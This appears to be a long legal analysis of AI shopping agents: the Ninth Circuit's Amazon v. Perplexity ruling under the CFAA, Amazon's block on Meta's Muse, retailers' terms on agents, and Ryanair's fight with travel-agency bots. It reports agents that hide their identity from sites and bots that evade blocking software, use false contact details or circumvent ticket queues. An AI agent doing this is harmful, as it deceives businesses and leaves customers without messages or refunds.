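Smith, writing for Tung and a third judge, began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. In federal law, "whoever" covers people and companies, and the assistant is neither. Smith wrote that "however advanced", it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers.

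That left either the user or Perplexity as the one accessing Amazon's store. The judges applied the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the user's browser made every request to Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses the store with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity's activities did not by themselves amount to entry. Because Amazon would probably fail to prove access, they did not consider whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved its loss.

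The judges found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies to Amazon's civil claim, because the words of the CFAA must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading, a customer who told Perplexity's assistant to shop might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

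The point about tools is sound, but it does little to resolve the case. Someone who sends a remote-controlled robot through a window has still entered the house, and "whoever" covers Perplexity as much as it covers Ana. The outcome depends almost entirely on the finding that Perplexity did not enter through its tool, which is based mainly on where the browser is located. The judges did not explain at length why choosing each click does not count as entry. They acknowledged that a provider might control its agent closely enough to enter a site through it, but they did not decide that case.

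The result fits the tool theory behind the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under that theory, Ana had to pay for the wrong hotel room, but here the theory protected the agent provider.

Amazon argued that the California statute was broader. Smith accepted that this might be true of its definition of access but held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because liability under the California statute also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because the judges named the user as the person responsible without explaining why Perplexity could not be a cause too. Even if Ana is the one accessing the computer, a company whose servers choose each click could be said to cause what her browser does.

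### Harm and the public interest

Amazon also had to prove irreparable harm, and the judges thought its evidence was weak. It had submitted statements that the assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". A court can treat a threatened loss of customers or goodwill as irreparable, but Smith contrasted Amazon's position with an earlier case in which US Customs had detained goods that an importer had already promised to new customers. Those customers would clearly not have received their orders, whereas a general decline in the quality of shopping on Amazon was more abstract. It was also unclear how much users would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

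Amazon could offer stronger evidence of poor shopping today, such as the results of Visa's autumn test.

The evidence on security was thin too. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and Perplexity said it had since dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

In balancing the hardships, the judges gave weight to the large sums Perplexity had spent on a product that an injunction would stop it from fully operating. On the public interest, Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". His views on hardship and the public interest depended heavily on his earlier finding that Perplexity's conduct was probably lawful under both statutes, so a business with a strong claim for breach of contract could argue that the same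 considerations favour it.

### How the earlier access cases compare

Smith reasoned that *Power Ventures* did not decide the appeal because the court in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) distinguishes the cases more clearly, on the ground that Power's own systems sent messages to Facebook directly, while Comet's requests pass through the user's machine. Later courts may well reconcile the two decisions this way, but Smith did not put it so firmly. *Power Ventures* remains binding, so a provider whose own computers enter customers' accounts after a cease-and-desist letter is still at risk.

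Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a California trial court decision. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded information that Facebook had already sent to users as they browsed. The court held that collecting the information from the user's computer was not access to Meta's servers, and it relied on the rule of lenity, as the Ninth Circuit later did.

Comet's assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, as Smith acknowledged, because it moves through the store and triggers new requests. But Perplexity's computers interact less directly with the site than Power's did, so Comet falls somewhere between the two cases.

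The definition of access came from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had used his own valid login to search a database for an improper purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The test under *Van Buren* is whether a person enters a part of the system that is closed to them, which lawyers often describe as whether a gate is up or down. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the dispute over Comet was instead about who had gone through the gate.

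In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, which required no login. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data is not access "without authorization". An agent that only compares room rates on a hotel's public pages is therefore unlikely to violate the CFAA, wherever its browser runs. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

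*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) is the most awkward comparison for Perplexity. Eric Goldman, a law professor, discusses it in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in the post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on his blog. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets, and RMG helped relay their requests. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. If only the user of a tool acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have pursued the brokers instead. Goldman also considers the opposite lesson, that Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. He expects courts to examine closely what each provider does to help its users, which would make litigation expensive and its results hard to predict.

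### Whether an agent must identify itself

When a browser requests a page, it normally sends a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the browser. (The term is older than AI agents.) Perplexity chose not to use the string to announce that the assistant was active. Smith placed this choice "at the core of the dispute", but the judges did not decide whether Perplexity should have done so, because they resolved the appeal on the question of access.

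Amazon says publicly that companies offering to buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compared Comet to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines. A shop that can't tell agents from people can't apply any policy on agents, even a generous one. For example, it can't ask for extra confirmation before an agent places an expensive order, or investigate a run of mistakes by one provider's software. Amazon also objected that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, as Ballard Spahr (2026) recounts. A business that must keep its customers' accounts secure has good reason to want to know when another company can see inside them.

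Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, Ana may enter her own account, and Amazon has no say in which software she uses to do it. Perplexity also says that customers' login details stay on their own devices, LexisNexis reports. Announcing the assistant would have had an obvious disadvantage for Perplexity, because Amazon could then have blocked it.

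Perplexity also argued that Amazon cared less about security than about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon denied, according to FindLaw. Amazon does have money at stake, because shoppers see fewer advertisements when an agent goes straight to a product. Its security concerns may still be valid, but this financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence of them, and the evidence Amazon gave the Ninth Circuit was weak.

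The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and other tools that often work through volunteers' accounts. If a platform's objection were enough to make using such a tool a form of hacking, the platform could shut down research into its own conduct. This is a strong argument against using a criminal statute but a weaker one against disclosure, because a legislature could require shopping agents to identify themselves without applying the same rule to research tools. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief for Amazon. Trade associations for American retailers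 and airlines also filed briefs, so interest in the question extends well beyond Amazon.

Comet doesn't fit well with either side's favoured comparison, a delivery app or Safari. A delivery app takes orders on its own site and deals with the restaurant as a separate company, whereas Comet works inside the customer's account. Safari works there too, but it doesn't choose the product. Both companies also tied disclosure to refusal. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that Amazon could turn it away, and Perplexity didn't disclose Comet's presence in order to avoid that. A rule could separate the two issues by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting the reasons for which a business may refuse them. This would remove Perplexity's best excuse for not identifying Comet.

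### What the court left open

The ruling removed a court order against Perplexity, but it did not give Comet a right to enter Amazon's store. It also does not stop Amazon from using technical measures to keep agents out. Smith confined the decision to the meaning of "access" in the two statutes and to the facts presented, and wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

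#### Contract and tort

In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. Those terms bind Ana, who accepted them when she opened her account. They don't automatically bind Perplexity, so Amazon would need to show that Perplexity had accepted them too. The accounts that Perplexity allegedly managed for Buy with Pro might help Amazon show this, since somebody had to agree to the terms to open them.

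Amazon could otherwise turn to tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists two possible claims. Tortious interference means deliberately causing someone to break a contract with another person. It fits the facts fairly well because Amazon had told Perplexity directly that it did not allow the agent, though Perplexity could reply that its customers made their own choice. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case Amazon's servers. It fits less well because a few extra page requests do servers little harm. The firm also mentions the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works.

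#### Agents that run on the provider's servers

When an agent's browser runs in the provider's data centre, the provider's computers contact the shop directly. Cooley warns that these agents carry greater legal risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid such direct connections. The ruling thus gives providers a legal reason to run their agents in the customer's own browser, where businesses find them harder to detect.

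#### The customers themselves

If Ana is the one who accesses the store, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. Amazon could close her account or, in theory, sue her for breach of contract. A CFAA claim against her looks much weaker. She has a valid login, which under *Van Buren* suggests that her access is authorized, and the Ninth Circuit was plainly reluctant to treat shoppers as criminals. But the court did not rule on whether users have authorization, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against them.

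Goldman sees a problem whichever way the law goes. If terms of service can make a visit unlawful, people could become liable by accident unless they check the rules of every site they use. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some power to exclude hostile visitors. Goldman expects owners to claim more power than they need.

### The rehearing request and the amended complaint

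Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit in August to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (Davis, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued in the trial court.

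On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint there, a day after it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's store directly. The accusation could reopen the question of access, because the judges tied their ruling to the record before them. If Amazon can prove it, the August decision will lose its main factual basis, and *Power Ventures* will again be the closest precedent.

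## Retailers that turn agents away

On 20 September 2026, nearly seven weeks after the Ninth Circuit ruled in Perplexity's favour, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. It did not need a court order, relying instead on a technical block and on terms its customers had accepted. Other businesses can use the same methods, and American law gives them wide freedom to do so, provided customers can still make purchases themselves.

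### Amazon's block on Muse

Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon that weekend saw a popup saying that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Meta declined, Constantin reports. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026).

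Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Meta never said Muse would be visiting. Amazon had also objected to Comet's anonymity. Muse's anonymity is the strongest reason for the block and the easiest to fix, since Meta would only have to add Muse's name to its requests.

Amazon also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already stated at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that each customer's Muse runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of Meta's systems. A second agent, Sentinel, reviews purchases and keeps card numbers and passwords away from Muse. Both companies' statements can therefore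 be true, since the agent may never see a password that Meta holds. Amazon's concern was reasonable, because at the time of the block Meta could in theory still read the data in a customer's virtual machine. Meta was already testing a version that would prevent this, which would address part of the concern.

The virtual machines are in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If Muse's requests reach Amazon from there, Meta is in a weaker position than Perplexity, which won its appeal because its requests came from the customer's computer.

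Amazon's third objection was that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Yet Amazon also objected that Muse can open a customer's purchase history when she asks it to, and an agent could use that access to take her history into account. In any case, a customer who prefers Muse's suggestions to Amazon's has made a choice about her own shopping.

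In its public objections, Amazon didn't mention the threat to its advertising income, which Herrera puts at $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue. In November its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon might admit outside agents that offered a "fair exchange of value". His remark suggests that Amazon thinks the security problems can be solved if the commercial terms are right.

Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, asks how Muse differs from a human assistant, whom Amazon would not and apparently could not stop from shopping for an employer. Amazon's terms strengthen his point, because they cover other people's use of a customer's account and simply make the customer responsible for it. The better answer is scale, since a human assistant knows one employer's password, while Meta could hold millions and learn what all those people buy. That is a reason to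 demand safeguards from Meta, but not much of a reason to deny Ana help with her shopping.

### What Amazon, eBay and Shopify forbid

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) allow agents under certain conditions. An agent must give its name in every request and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. It may not imitate human typing speed or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. It must also stay out if Amazon asks it to, and Amazon may limit any agent "at our sole discretion". Muse would therefore have no right to enter even if it identified itself. ConductAtlas' *amazon conditions of use*, a monitoring service's record of the terms, shows that the clause was still in force six days before the block. Amazon has announced similar rules for agents that merchants use to manage their sales on its site.

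The online marketplace eBay is stricter. Its user agreement of February 2026 forbids "buy-for-me agents" and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay has given express permission. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* (Morton, 2026) compares the new clause with the old one, which already prohibited every "automated means" of access, so the change mostly spells out an existing ban. The new clause also covers agents that ask the customer before ordering, so Ana would need eBay's permission to use one even if she approved the order herself. In a statement published by CX Network, eBay defended its rules as a way to keep activity on the site predictable and safe.

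Shopify supplies the software and checkout for other companies' online shops. Shopify (2026) prohibits the use of "AI tools (including but not limited to agentic AI)" without its permission in its consumer terms, and elsewhere requires that permission in writing. These terms cover Shopify's own services, such as its Shop Pay checkout, while each merchant sets its own terms of sale. A small shop might therefore welcome Ana's agent while Shopify forbids the agent to use Shop Pay, the shop's quickest way to pay. Shopify does offer developers an approved route. Its *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes tools that let an agent fill a cart and then hand the checkout to the buyer.

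Shopify and eBay also address agents in robots.txt, a file that sets out which parts of a website automated visitors may access. Shopify's version prohibits any process "that completes payment without a final review step", according to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025). eBay added a similar line in December 2025, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* notes that such instructions are not legally binding, but they are still useful to a business that later has to prove an agent provider knew its wishes.

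### Amazon's "Buy for Me" and the small shops

In April 2025, Amazon introduced its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other merchants. It displays their goods in the Amazon app, including those of brands that do not sell on Amazon. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* points out that eBay's new clause would prohibit Buy for Me on eBay.

In early 2026 small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Morton summarises their worries as wrong prices, trouble fulfilling orders and damage to buyers' trust. Angie Chua, who runs the California stationery company Bobo Design Studio, told reporters she learned of the listings when orders arrived from unfamiliar Amazon email addresses. She had chosen not to sell on Amazon. Amazon replied that the programme brought merchants new customers and that any business could opt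 out by email.

An opt-out doesn't meet Amazon's own demand that agents respect a business's decision about taking part, because a shop can't decide about a programme it has never heard of. In one respect, the shops have a stronger complaint than Amazon has about Muse, because Amazon displayed their goods before any customer asked for them, whereas Muse visits a store because a customer sent it. If the listing shows an item that sold out months ago, the shop has to disappoint a buyer it never sought.

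Amazon's guidance for website owners describes another tool, Amzn-User, which fetches live web pages to answer customers' questions. The tool identifies itself, but it "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because a user can initiate its visits. Perplexity makes a similar argument in defense of Comet.

A small shop can block Amazon's agent if the shop can recognise it, and can forbid automated orders in its terms. Copyright may protect the shop's photographs and product descriptions, but not its prices. Trademark law lets Amazon name the brands it offers but not imply that they are partners. Few small shops could afford to sue over any of this, and none has Meta's bargaining power.

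### The freedom to refuse and the force of terms

A private business in the United States may generally choose whom it deals with, but civil rights law creates exceptions. For example, a hotel may not turn people away because of their race, colour, religion or national origin. An old common-law rule also requires innkeepers with a free room to take in any orderly traveller who can pay. These rules protect Ana, so a hotel that blocks her agent but accepts her own booking has not refused her, unless the block is a cover for discrimination.

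The hotel therefore doesn't need a contract to impose a technical block, because it controls its own server and can decline to answer a request. It needs contract terms only if it wants something more, such as damages or a ground for closing her account.

American courts generally hold customers to terms they never read if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the customer did something that clearly signalled agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link at the bottom of each page was not enough, even close to the checkout buttons, because nothing told the buyer that ordering meant accepting the terms. Courts usually accept a notice beside the button, but they have disagreed about Amazon's. The Second Circuit found in *Nicosia v. Amazon* (2016) that reasonable people could differ over whether the checkout page gave enough notice. A year later,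 in *Wiseley v. Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit found the notices on the checkout and registration pages sufficient. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to prohibit automated access expressly and to get customers' consent conspicuously.

If Ana's agent opened the account and ticked the box, a court that sees the agent as her tool would probably treat the click as hers. She would then have accepted, through the agent, a term that forbids using it.

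Repeated use after a warning can also amount to acceptance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried Register.com's database every day and received the database's terms with each answer. The Second Circuit held that Verio could not keep taking the data while rejecting terms it knew about. Amazon's popup has a similar effect, because a customer who reads it and sends Muse back can hardly claim ignorance. Meta knows the terms too, though it could argue that its customers make the requests, whereas Verio made its own.

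If the hotel recognises an agent, takes the money and invokes its ban on agents only when room prices rise, Ana can argue that the hotel waived the ban by accepting the booking.

### Refusals under antitrust law

Antitrust law, which protects competition, limits what powerful companies can do. A single hotel in a city with many hotels can ignore most of these limits, but Amazon may not be able to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it unlawfully maintains a monopoly among online superstores.

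Even a monopolist may usually refuse to deal with a rival. The Supreme Court affirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) and placed the main exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), near the outer limit of antitrust liability. The defendant in *Aspen* owned three of the resort's four ski mountains. It stopped offering a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld the verdict against the defendant because it had apparently given up sales to harm a competitor.

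Meta's claim would probably fail in an American court. Meta could point to a similarity with *Aspen*, since Amazon is turning away orders at full retail price and has its own shopping assistants. But the joint ticket in *Aspen* had run for years, whereas Amazon never agreed to deal with Muse. Protecting advertising income is also an ordinary business motive, and Muse's users can still buy from Amazon themselves. European competition law is somewhat stricter with dominant companies.

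Two other kinds of refusal carry more risk. If several large retailers agreed to shut Muse out, a court could treat the agreement as an unlawful boycott. A monopolist may also break the law by refusing to do business with anyone who deals with its rival, as a newspaper did in *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951) when it rejected advertisers who also used a local radio station. Amazon would invite comparison with the newspaper if it expelled merchants for letting Muse buy from their own websites.

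### Customers who need an agent because of a disability

Suppose Ana is blind, and the hotel's booking calendar does not work with her screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud. Her agent can operate the calendar, so blocking the agent comes close to refusing Ana.

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless a change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied the Act to a website and app because they connected customers to physical restaurants. The same reasoning covers a hotel. Courts disagree about businesses that exist only online. In *Earll v. eBay* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected a deaf user's claim because eBay's services had no connection to a physical place, but some courts elsewhere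 have applied the Act to purely online services.

The hotel may not be able to refuse Ana's agent just because she could telephone. In *Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012), a woman with muscular dystrophy wanted to use a Segway, an upright two-wheeled scooter, at Disneyland, and Disney offered a wheelchair or a seated scooter instead. The Ninth Circuit said a change can be necessary even when the customer has another way in. It expected businesses to consider new devices that give disabled guests an experience closer to everyone else's. Disney could still exclude Segways if it proved they were unsafe.

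By analogy, a general fear of bots would not justify blocking Ana's agent, but evidence that this agent exposes customers' passwords might. The analogy is imperfect, because a Segway does not send guests' data to another company. A simpler option is for the hotel to make its booking calendar work with screen readers, which would meet much of Ana's need without settling whether the hotel must admit agents. The hotel should also check its CAPTCHAs, since a picture puzzle can shut out a blind customer who has no agent.

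### When automated buying breaks the law

For event tickets, Congress has gone further than letting sellers refuse agents. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It makes it illegal to bypass a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It also prohibits anyone who took part in the bypass, or should have known about it, from selling the tickets. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, so a ticket company can't use it to sue an agent provider.

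The Act's central prohibition is on circumventing a seller's controls, with or without a bot, and it does not ban bots as such. If Ana's agent waits in the online queue and buys two tickets where the limit is six, it has circumvented nothing. If it opens 50 sessions to improve her place, or solves a test meant to keep software out of the queue, somebody has probably broken the law. It matters less here whose computer made the request, because the offence is circumvention rather than access, but a court would still have to decide whether Ana or the provider committed it.

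The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company bought nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year through thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. It alleges that the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. The next month the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, accusing them of knowingly letting brokers exceed ticket limits and then profiting from the resales.

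All these cases concern bulk buying for resale. The Act protects a fair chance at scarce goods, which is a good reason to restrict an agent even when its user is honest. Scarcity is seldom a problem with ordinary hotel rooms or travel adapters. A retailer selling a limited run of trainers could reasonably copy the Act's approach in its own terms of sale, by enforcing a limit per customer that includes orders placed by an agent.

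### Serving the customer whose agent is blocked

A business that blocks an agent should make sure the customer finds out. If the hotel returns only an error, the agent may tell Ana there are no rooms, and she will believe it. A clear notice would explain that the hotel doesn't accept this agent, that rooms are available, and how she can book one herself. Amazon's popup included the first of these. The hotel should also offer her the same price as everyone else and, if possible, a link to the room her agent had selected.

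Bookings the agent made before the block remain valid, and Ana keeps any right she has to cancel them or claim a refund. She may have let her agent handle the confirmation emails, so the hotel needs a way for her to find her bookings without the agent.

The hotel needs a person to answer the phone for customers who can't easily use the website. In *Robles*, Domino's argued that its telephone line was an adequate substitute for an accessible website. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the company in 2021, noting that the customer had twice waited on hold for more than 45 minutes.

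Suspending the customer's account is a much more serious step, but the terms generally permit it. Amazon may close accounts "in its sole discretion", Shopify may do so "for any reason", and eBay claims a similar power, according to ConductAtlas' *ebay user agreement*. American contract law implies a duty of good faith, but courts seldom let it override such an express right. Discrimination law still applies, and so does consumer law if, for example, the business keeps a customer's unused gift balance.

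A suspended customer also has little practical recourse. Amazon's terms, as ConductAtlas recorded them in September 2026, replaced court proceedings with compulsory arbitration. The customer would have to spend 60 days negotiating and then bring her case alone before a private arbitrator, unless it was small enough for a small claims court.

Suspending Ana's account is also disproportionate in most cases. She may not know that her agent broke a rule, and at Amazon she could lose access to films and books she has paid for, because Amazon's licences end when a customer breaches the conditions. Blocking the agent already stops the conduct the business objects to. If the agent keeps getting back in, the business can warn Ana directly, end the agent's session and ask her to change her password. It should suspend an account only for fraud, when someone else may have taken it over, or when a customer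 who has understood the warning deliberately helps the agent evade the block.

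## Ryanair and the online travel agencies

Ryanair, Europe's largest airline by passenger traffic, has spent years trying to stop online travel agencies from booking its flights for customers. These agencies, such as Booking.com and eDreams, sell flights and hotels from many companies on one site. Ryanair wanted to be the only online seller of its seats, so it used blocking software, lawsuits and identity checks on the agencies' customers. In December 2025 the Italian competition authority fined Ryanair about €256 million for obstructing the agencies. Ryanair has appealed, but the decision suggests that a powerful business in Europe has less freedom to turn intermediaries away than Amazon has in the United States.

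Online travel agencies sold millions of Ryanair seats without the airline's permission, and several signed agreements with it only after years of litigation. That makes them an awkward example for Amazon, which has cited them as a model of openness for shopping agents.

### How the agencies booked seats

Suppose Ana buys a Ryanair flight from an agency that has no agreement with the airline. The agency's software has copied the flight and its price from Ryanair's website, which is called screen scraping. Ana gives the agency her email address and card number. The agency or its contractor then uses a bot to book the seat through an account on Ryanair's website. The bot enters Ana's name as the passenger, but often a different email address and card, so Ryanair may be unable to contact or refund her.

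The most detailed evidence comes from Ryanair's lawsuit that ended in the US District Court for the District of Delaware's opinion in *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025). Booking.com sold 518,249 Ryanair flights through a contractor, Etraveli, in the year to February 2023. Ryanair said this was 2.8% of the flights that agencies sold for it, which implies a total of about 18.5 million.

### Lost messages, lost refunds and hidden fees

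Ryanair's computer expert, Iain Lopata, made ten test bookings on Booking.com in the summer of 2023. None of the email addresses or card numbers that reached Ryanair matched the ones he had typed. He still received all ten flight confirmations, presumably because Booking.com or its contractor forwarded them. A passenger who books this way therefore depends on someone to forward every message from Ryanair, including one about a flight change the night before departure.

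Dara Brady, a Ryanair executive, testified that the airline had sometimes refunded cards belonging to agencies and that the money never reached the customer. His evidence about Booking.com came from only two chat conversations with customers, and the trial did not establish how many passengers lost money.

European law places much of the risk of a lost message on the airline. Under the EU's 2004 regulation on air passengers' rights, an airline that cancels a flight generally owes compensation unless it told the passenger at least two weeks ahead. In *Krijgsman v SLM* (2017), the airline told the travel agency more than a month before departure, but the agency passed this on to the passenger only ten days before. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the airline still owed compensation, though it could try to recover the money from the agency. In *Airhelp v Laudamotion* (2021),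 the Court left open the possibility that notice to an intermediary could count if the passenger had expressly authorised the intermediary to receive it. American agency law is more favourable to the business, because the intermediary needs only apparent authority to receive the message.

The 2004 regulation also entitles the passenger to a refund within seven days if the airline cancels, but it doesn't specify what happens if the airline pays the agency and the agency keeps the money. A passenger is safer if the intermediary sells the trip in its own name. On the Beach, a British package holiday company, refunded its customers when Ryanair cancelled their flights, so they had their money while the two companies argued over about £2 million. In 2023 the English High Court ordered Ryanair to reimburse On the Beach.

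Ryanair also complains that agencies hide their own fees in the price of a seat or bag. Travel Weekly reports that, according to Ryanair, a court found eDreams's seat prices misleading because they did not disclose an additional fee. It also reports a ruling that Ryanair's own fee for processing refunds of government taxes was void.

### Blocking software and identity checks

Ryanair's first defence was Shield, software that looks for bots on its website. Shield ran a quick test before each payment, to avoid keeping genuine customers waiting, and a fuller analysis afterwards to improve its block list. According to a Ryanair data scientist, agencies' bots made more than 99% of the purchases that Shield blocked. Judging by Booking.com's sales, a great many other bot purchases got through.

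When an agency booking did get through, Ryanair asked the passenger to confirm their contact details and to let a contractor, GetID, match their face to their passport photograph for a fee of €0.35. About 600,000 passengers completed the online check in the year to February 2023, and many needed several attempts. The *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025) of AGCM, the Italian competition authority, records that the charges that opened the Italian case included a complaint that passengers had to unlock their bookings themselves before they could check in online and fly. Ryanair also made suspected agency customers, but not people who had booked directly, verify their payment details before it would issue a refund.

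The refund check had a clear purpose because money had already gone to the wrong cards. The face scan is harder to justify because an airline can confirm an email address without one. Both checks put the work on passengers, who may not have known that the agency had given Ryanair someone else's details. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in October 2024 into whether the identity checks comply with EU data protection law.

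### Deals with approved agencies

In November 2023 the Irish High Court held that Ryanair's terms of use bound Flightbox, a company that scraped the airline's website for travel agencies, and permanently prohibited Flightbox from using bots on the site. Amazon would need a similar finding to enforce its own terms against Perplexity.

Several agencies then approached Ryanair for agreements, and Love Holidays signed the first in January 2024, according to Ryanair's *20F Statement 2026* (2026), its annual report to American investors. The agency may display Ryanair's flights and prices, but the passenger confirms the purchase on Ryanair's website. The agency can add a fee or offer a discount if it discloses this. Ryanair receives the passenger's real contact details, and she can manage her booking directly with the airline. She must receive a prompt refund if the airline cancels. Booking.com's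 owner also reached a deal with Ryanair in August 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ryanair agrees deal with Booking.com owner* reports that customers who book through the owner's sites will be able to receive essential flight updates directly.

These terms address most of the harm to passengers, but they also give Ryanair control over how its competitors sell. Traditional travel agencies have a separate booking channel, Travel Agent Direct. Giuseppe Ciminnisi, president of the Italian agencies' association Fiavet, told Il Sole 24 Ore (2025) that Ryanair kept its lowest fares off that channel and sold them only on its own website.

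eDreams has refused Ryanair's terms. It promised the Irish High Court that it would stop using Travel Agent Direct, as ch-aviation's *Ryanair wins Irish court order against OTA eDreams* reports. Ryanair is also suing it over screen scraping, and in July 2026 the court rejected eDreams's argument that Irish judges had no jurisdiction over that claim, according to Corry (2026), in *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court*.

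### Ryanair v. Booking.com

Ryanair sued Booking.com and four related companies in Delaware in September 2020 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Judge William Bryson narrowed the case before trial, ruling that scraping most of Ryanair's pages was not unauthorized access because anyone could open them. Access to the payment page could be unauthorized, because it required an account that Ryanair could refuse.

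In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had induced Etraveli to enter the account area without authorization and with intent to defraud. The jury put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000, the minimum for such a claim. On 22 January 2025 Bryson overturned the verdict because Ryanair had proved at most $2,457.72 in losses.

Ryanair had tried to count four kinds of cost. It attributed $9,912 in identity checks to Booking.com, but its passengers had already paid for those. It claimed $112,000 in customer service salaries without showing how much of the staff's time went on dealing with false details rather than late flights or lost bags. It claimed $49,234 in fees for its reservation database, which cost the same however a passenger booked. That left the cost of running Shield, and Ryanair's witness couldn't say what the airline had paid for it in the first half of the year. In Amazon's case against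 Perplexity, the trial court had easily accepted Amazon's evidence of loss.

Bryson did accept that false contact details could count as damage to Ryanair's data. He had also allowed Ryanair to argue that Booking.com was liable for inducing someone else to access Ryanair's website. Both points could matter to an agent provider whose software invents an email address to complete a form. No higher court reviewed them, because the agreement with Booking.com's owner ended Ryanair's appeal.

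### The Italian competition decision

EU competition law allows a company to hold a dominant position but prohibits it from abusing that position. A dominant company may not obstruct competitors in some ways that a smaller company may. The Italian authority applied this rule to Ryanair, which sold flights, an essential input for travel agencies, and also competed with those agencies.

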